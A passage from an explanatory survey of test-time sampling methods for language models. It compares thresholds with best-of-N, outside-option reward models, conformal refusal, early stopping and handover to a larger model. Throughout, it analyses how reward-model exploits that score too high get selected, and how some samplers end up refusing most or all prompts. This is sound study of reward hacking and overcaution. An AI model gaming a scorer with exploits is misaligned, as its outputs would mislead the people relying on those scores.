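A threshold doesn't filter out exploits, because it removes only low scores and an exploit's score is too high. In the three-answer example, exploits make up 1% of answers with no threshold, 10% with a threshold of 0.8, and 100% with any threshold between 0.8 and 1.0. Making the test stricter therefore makes the accepted answers worse, and a system that refuses when no candidate passes would end up answering only when it finds an exploit.

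Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for right-or-wrong tasks. The sampler returns a random candidate among those that pass, or abstains if none do. Let $s$ be the fraction of base-model answers that pass, and $a$ the fraction that both pass and are correct. The chance of returning a correct answer is

$$\frac{a}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big)$$

The first factor, $a/s$, is the precision of the test, the share of passing answers that are correct. The second is the chance that at least one candidate passes. Drawing more candidates reduces abstentions but cannot raise the success rate on a prompt above $a/s$.

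If only the good answer counts as correct and the threshold is 0.8, precision is 90%, meaning that 90% of passing answers are good. The threshold returns a good answer 73% of the time with 16 draws and close to 90% with 64, while best-of-N does so 67% of the time with 16 draws but only 52% with 64. Iyengar shows that choosing the top score replaces the average precision of passing answers with the precision at the very top of the scale, which is zero here. A fixed threshold also lets exploits through, but extra draws don't raise their share of the accepted answers as they do with best-of-N. Sampling from the top fraction has the same advantage.

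Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help either. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Iyengar proves that a majority vote lowers the best achievable precision whenever it increases acceptances of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptances of right ones. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

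### Learning what counts as acceptable

Because scores trained on pairwise comparisons are only relative, any fixed threshold on them is somewhat arbitrary. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, address this by letting labellers reject all the answers they see. Economists call such a choice an outside option. The new model gives the probability that a labeller chooses answer $y_i$ as

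$$\frac{e^{R(y_i)}}{1+\sum_j e^{R(y_j)}}$$

where the 1 in the denominator represents rejecting everything. A score of zero now has a meaning: a labeller who saw only that answer would accept it half the time. The standard depends on the prompt, since people may tolerate small errors in a poem that they would not tolerate in a factual answer.

Their sampler works in small batches:

1. Draw a batch of answers, for example 16 out of a total budget of 32.
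2. Compare the highest score so far with a threshold, and return that answer if it exceeds the threshold.
3. Otherwise draw the next batch and repeat.
4. If the budget runs out, return the best answer found or no answer at all.

In the cautious mode, the threshold rises with the number of answers drawn, because a larger batch has more chances to contain an overrated answer. Rho and Lee collect scores on hard prompts, where the base model rarely produces an acceptable answer. They choose the threshold $\tau_N$ so that $F(\tau_N)^N=F(0)$, where $F(\tau)$ is the share of those scores at or below $\tau$. The best of $N$ answers to a hard prompt then passes as often as a single answer would with a threshold of zero. Their thresholds rose from 0.26 for four answers to 0.75 for 32.

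In a test on film reviews, a 270-million-parameter model continued the openings of reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the simulated labels and the true reward, with positive text counting as acceptable. Compared with best-of-32, the cautious mode cut false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63. But it also failed to approve 548 acceptable answers, up from 74, so the share of acceptable answers it approved fell from 95.4% to 65.7%.

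Much of the headline 70% reduction comes from approving fewer answers. Approvals fell by 36%, and the error rate among them fell from 12% to just under 6%, which is a real improvement but smaller than 70%.

In the fast mode, the threshold stays at zero and the sampler stops once the best answer so far exceeds it. Average time per prompt fell by over 22%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, while false acceptances rose slightly to 225. A developer can use the same reward model to get fewer bad answers or faster responses, but this experiment doesn't show both gains at once.

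The outside option could help against exploits if labellers see and reject them, since training would then push their scores below zero. If exploits are too rare to appear in the labelled data, the new reward model can overrate them as the old one did. The threshold calibration would not reveal this error because it uses only the reward model's own scores.

### When to refuse

KL divergence is a poor guide to whether refusing is sensible. Suppose the sampler returns a fixed refusal message whenever no candidate passes, and the base model would write that exact message once in a million answers. In the three-answer example, the divergence rises to nearly 9 nats, even though the message is harmless.

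Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, build refusals into the distribution of candidates. Each draw is a refusal with a small probability $b$ and an ordinary base-model answer otherwise, and refusals always pass the threshold. If a fraction $s$ of base-model answers pass, the share of prompts that end in a refusal is

$$\frac{b}{b+(1-b)\,s}$$

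With $b=0.01$, this is 9% when one in ten answers passes and 50% when one in a hundred does. The average number of draws is at most $1/b$, so the sampler needs no separate fallback for prompts where nothing else passes.

Emmenegger and colleagues set the threshold using answers whose errors people have labelled, to keep the average error rate on similar new prompts below a chosen limit. This guards against high-scoring mistakes that appear in the labelled data, but it can do so by refusing to answer. A stricter threshold sometimes raises the error rate, so their calibration rule replaces the estimated error with an upper bound that never increases as the threshold rises. In the three-answer example with $b=0.01$ and an exploit scoring just under 1, the idealised version of this bound is about 50% at every threshold that admits exploits. A developer who wanted at most 10% exploits would get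 a sampler that always refuses, although a threshold of 0.8 would have kept exploits to 9%. In their experiments on biographies and mathematics, they found that the adjustment made little difference and that their method gave more useful answers than deleting doubtful claims afterwards.

A sampler can also refuse before finishing an answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) treats refusal as an action with its own reward, $r_\perp$, which represents the value of passing the question to a person or another model. At each token, the sampler estimates the expected final reward for continuing and stops if that estimate is below $r_\perp$. With exact estimates, this rule is never worse on average than always finishing or always refusing, because it refuses only when refusing is worth more than continuing.

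The experiments omit the KL penalty and use a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so the expected reward is the probability of a correct final answer. A small network estimates this probability from the language model's internal activations. It is trained on completed answers whose correctness is known, so it learns from true outcomes rather than a proxy reward.

On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When it refused 90% of the questions, it was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. These gains in reliability are large, but they leave nine users in ten without an answer. In these results, a higher $r_\perp$ causes more refusals, and accuracy on the answered questions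 rises with the refusal rate. Davidov and colleagues mistakenly write that a lower $r_\perp$ gives higher accuracy on those questions.

### Handing over to a stronger model

Passing a failed prompt to a better model avoids both a poor answer and a refusal. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, do this at each step of a solution, so that a large model works only on the steps where a small one does badly:

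1. The small model $\pi_S$ drafts $n$ versions of the next reasoning step.
2. For each draft, compute an adjusted score, $\hat r(y)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_B(y)}{\pi_S(y)}$, where $\pi_B$ is the large model.
3. Pick one draft by soft best-of-N, using the adjusted scores.
4. Keep it if its adjusted score reaches a fixed threshold. Otherwise the large model writes $n$ versions of the step, and soft best-of-N picks one of those.

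The second term of the adjusted score corrects for drafting with the small model instead of the large one. It lowers the score of any step that the small model is more likely to write than the large model is. Without the threshold, the distribution of chosen steps approaches the large model's KL-regularised target as $n$ grows. The large model can compute the probability of a finished draft step much faster than it can write the step itself.

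The guarantee requires impractically many drafts. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, ensuring a divergence below one nat takes more than $10^{17}$ drafts per step, even if the two models are identical, so the evidence for small $n$ is experimental. Geuter and colleagues tested pairs of Qwen models on five mathematics and science benchmarks. With 4 or 16 drafts, the sampler kept the small model's step 77–92% of the time and finished up to 28% sooner than soft best-of-N with the large model alone. It was more accurate than the small model alone and usually slightly less accurate than the large model. Removing the handover lowered accuracy, though by less as $n$ grew.

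The method sometimes rejects a correct step because the large model would have worded it differently, which wastes computation but does little harm. Accepting a wrong step is more serious. If the small model is 100 times as likely as the large one to write a flawed step, the adjustment lowers the step's score by only 0.23 points. A flawed step with a reward of 0.8 would still clear the threshold of 0.5, so the large model would not replace it.
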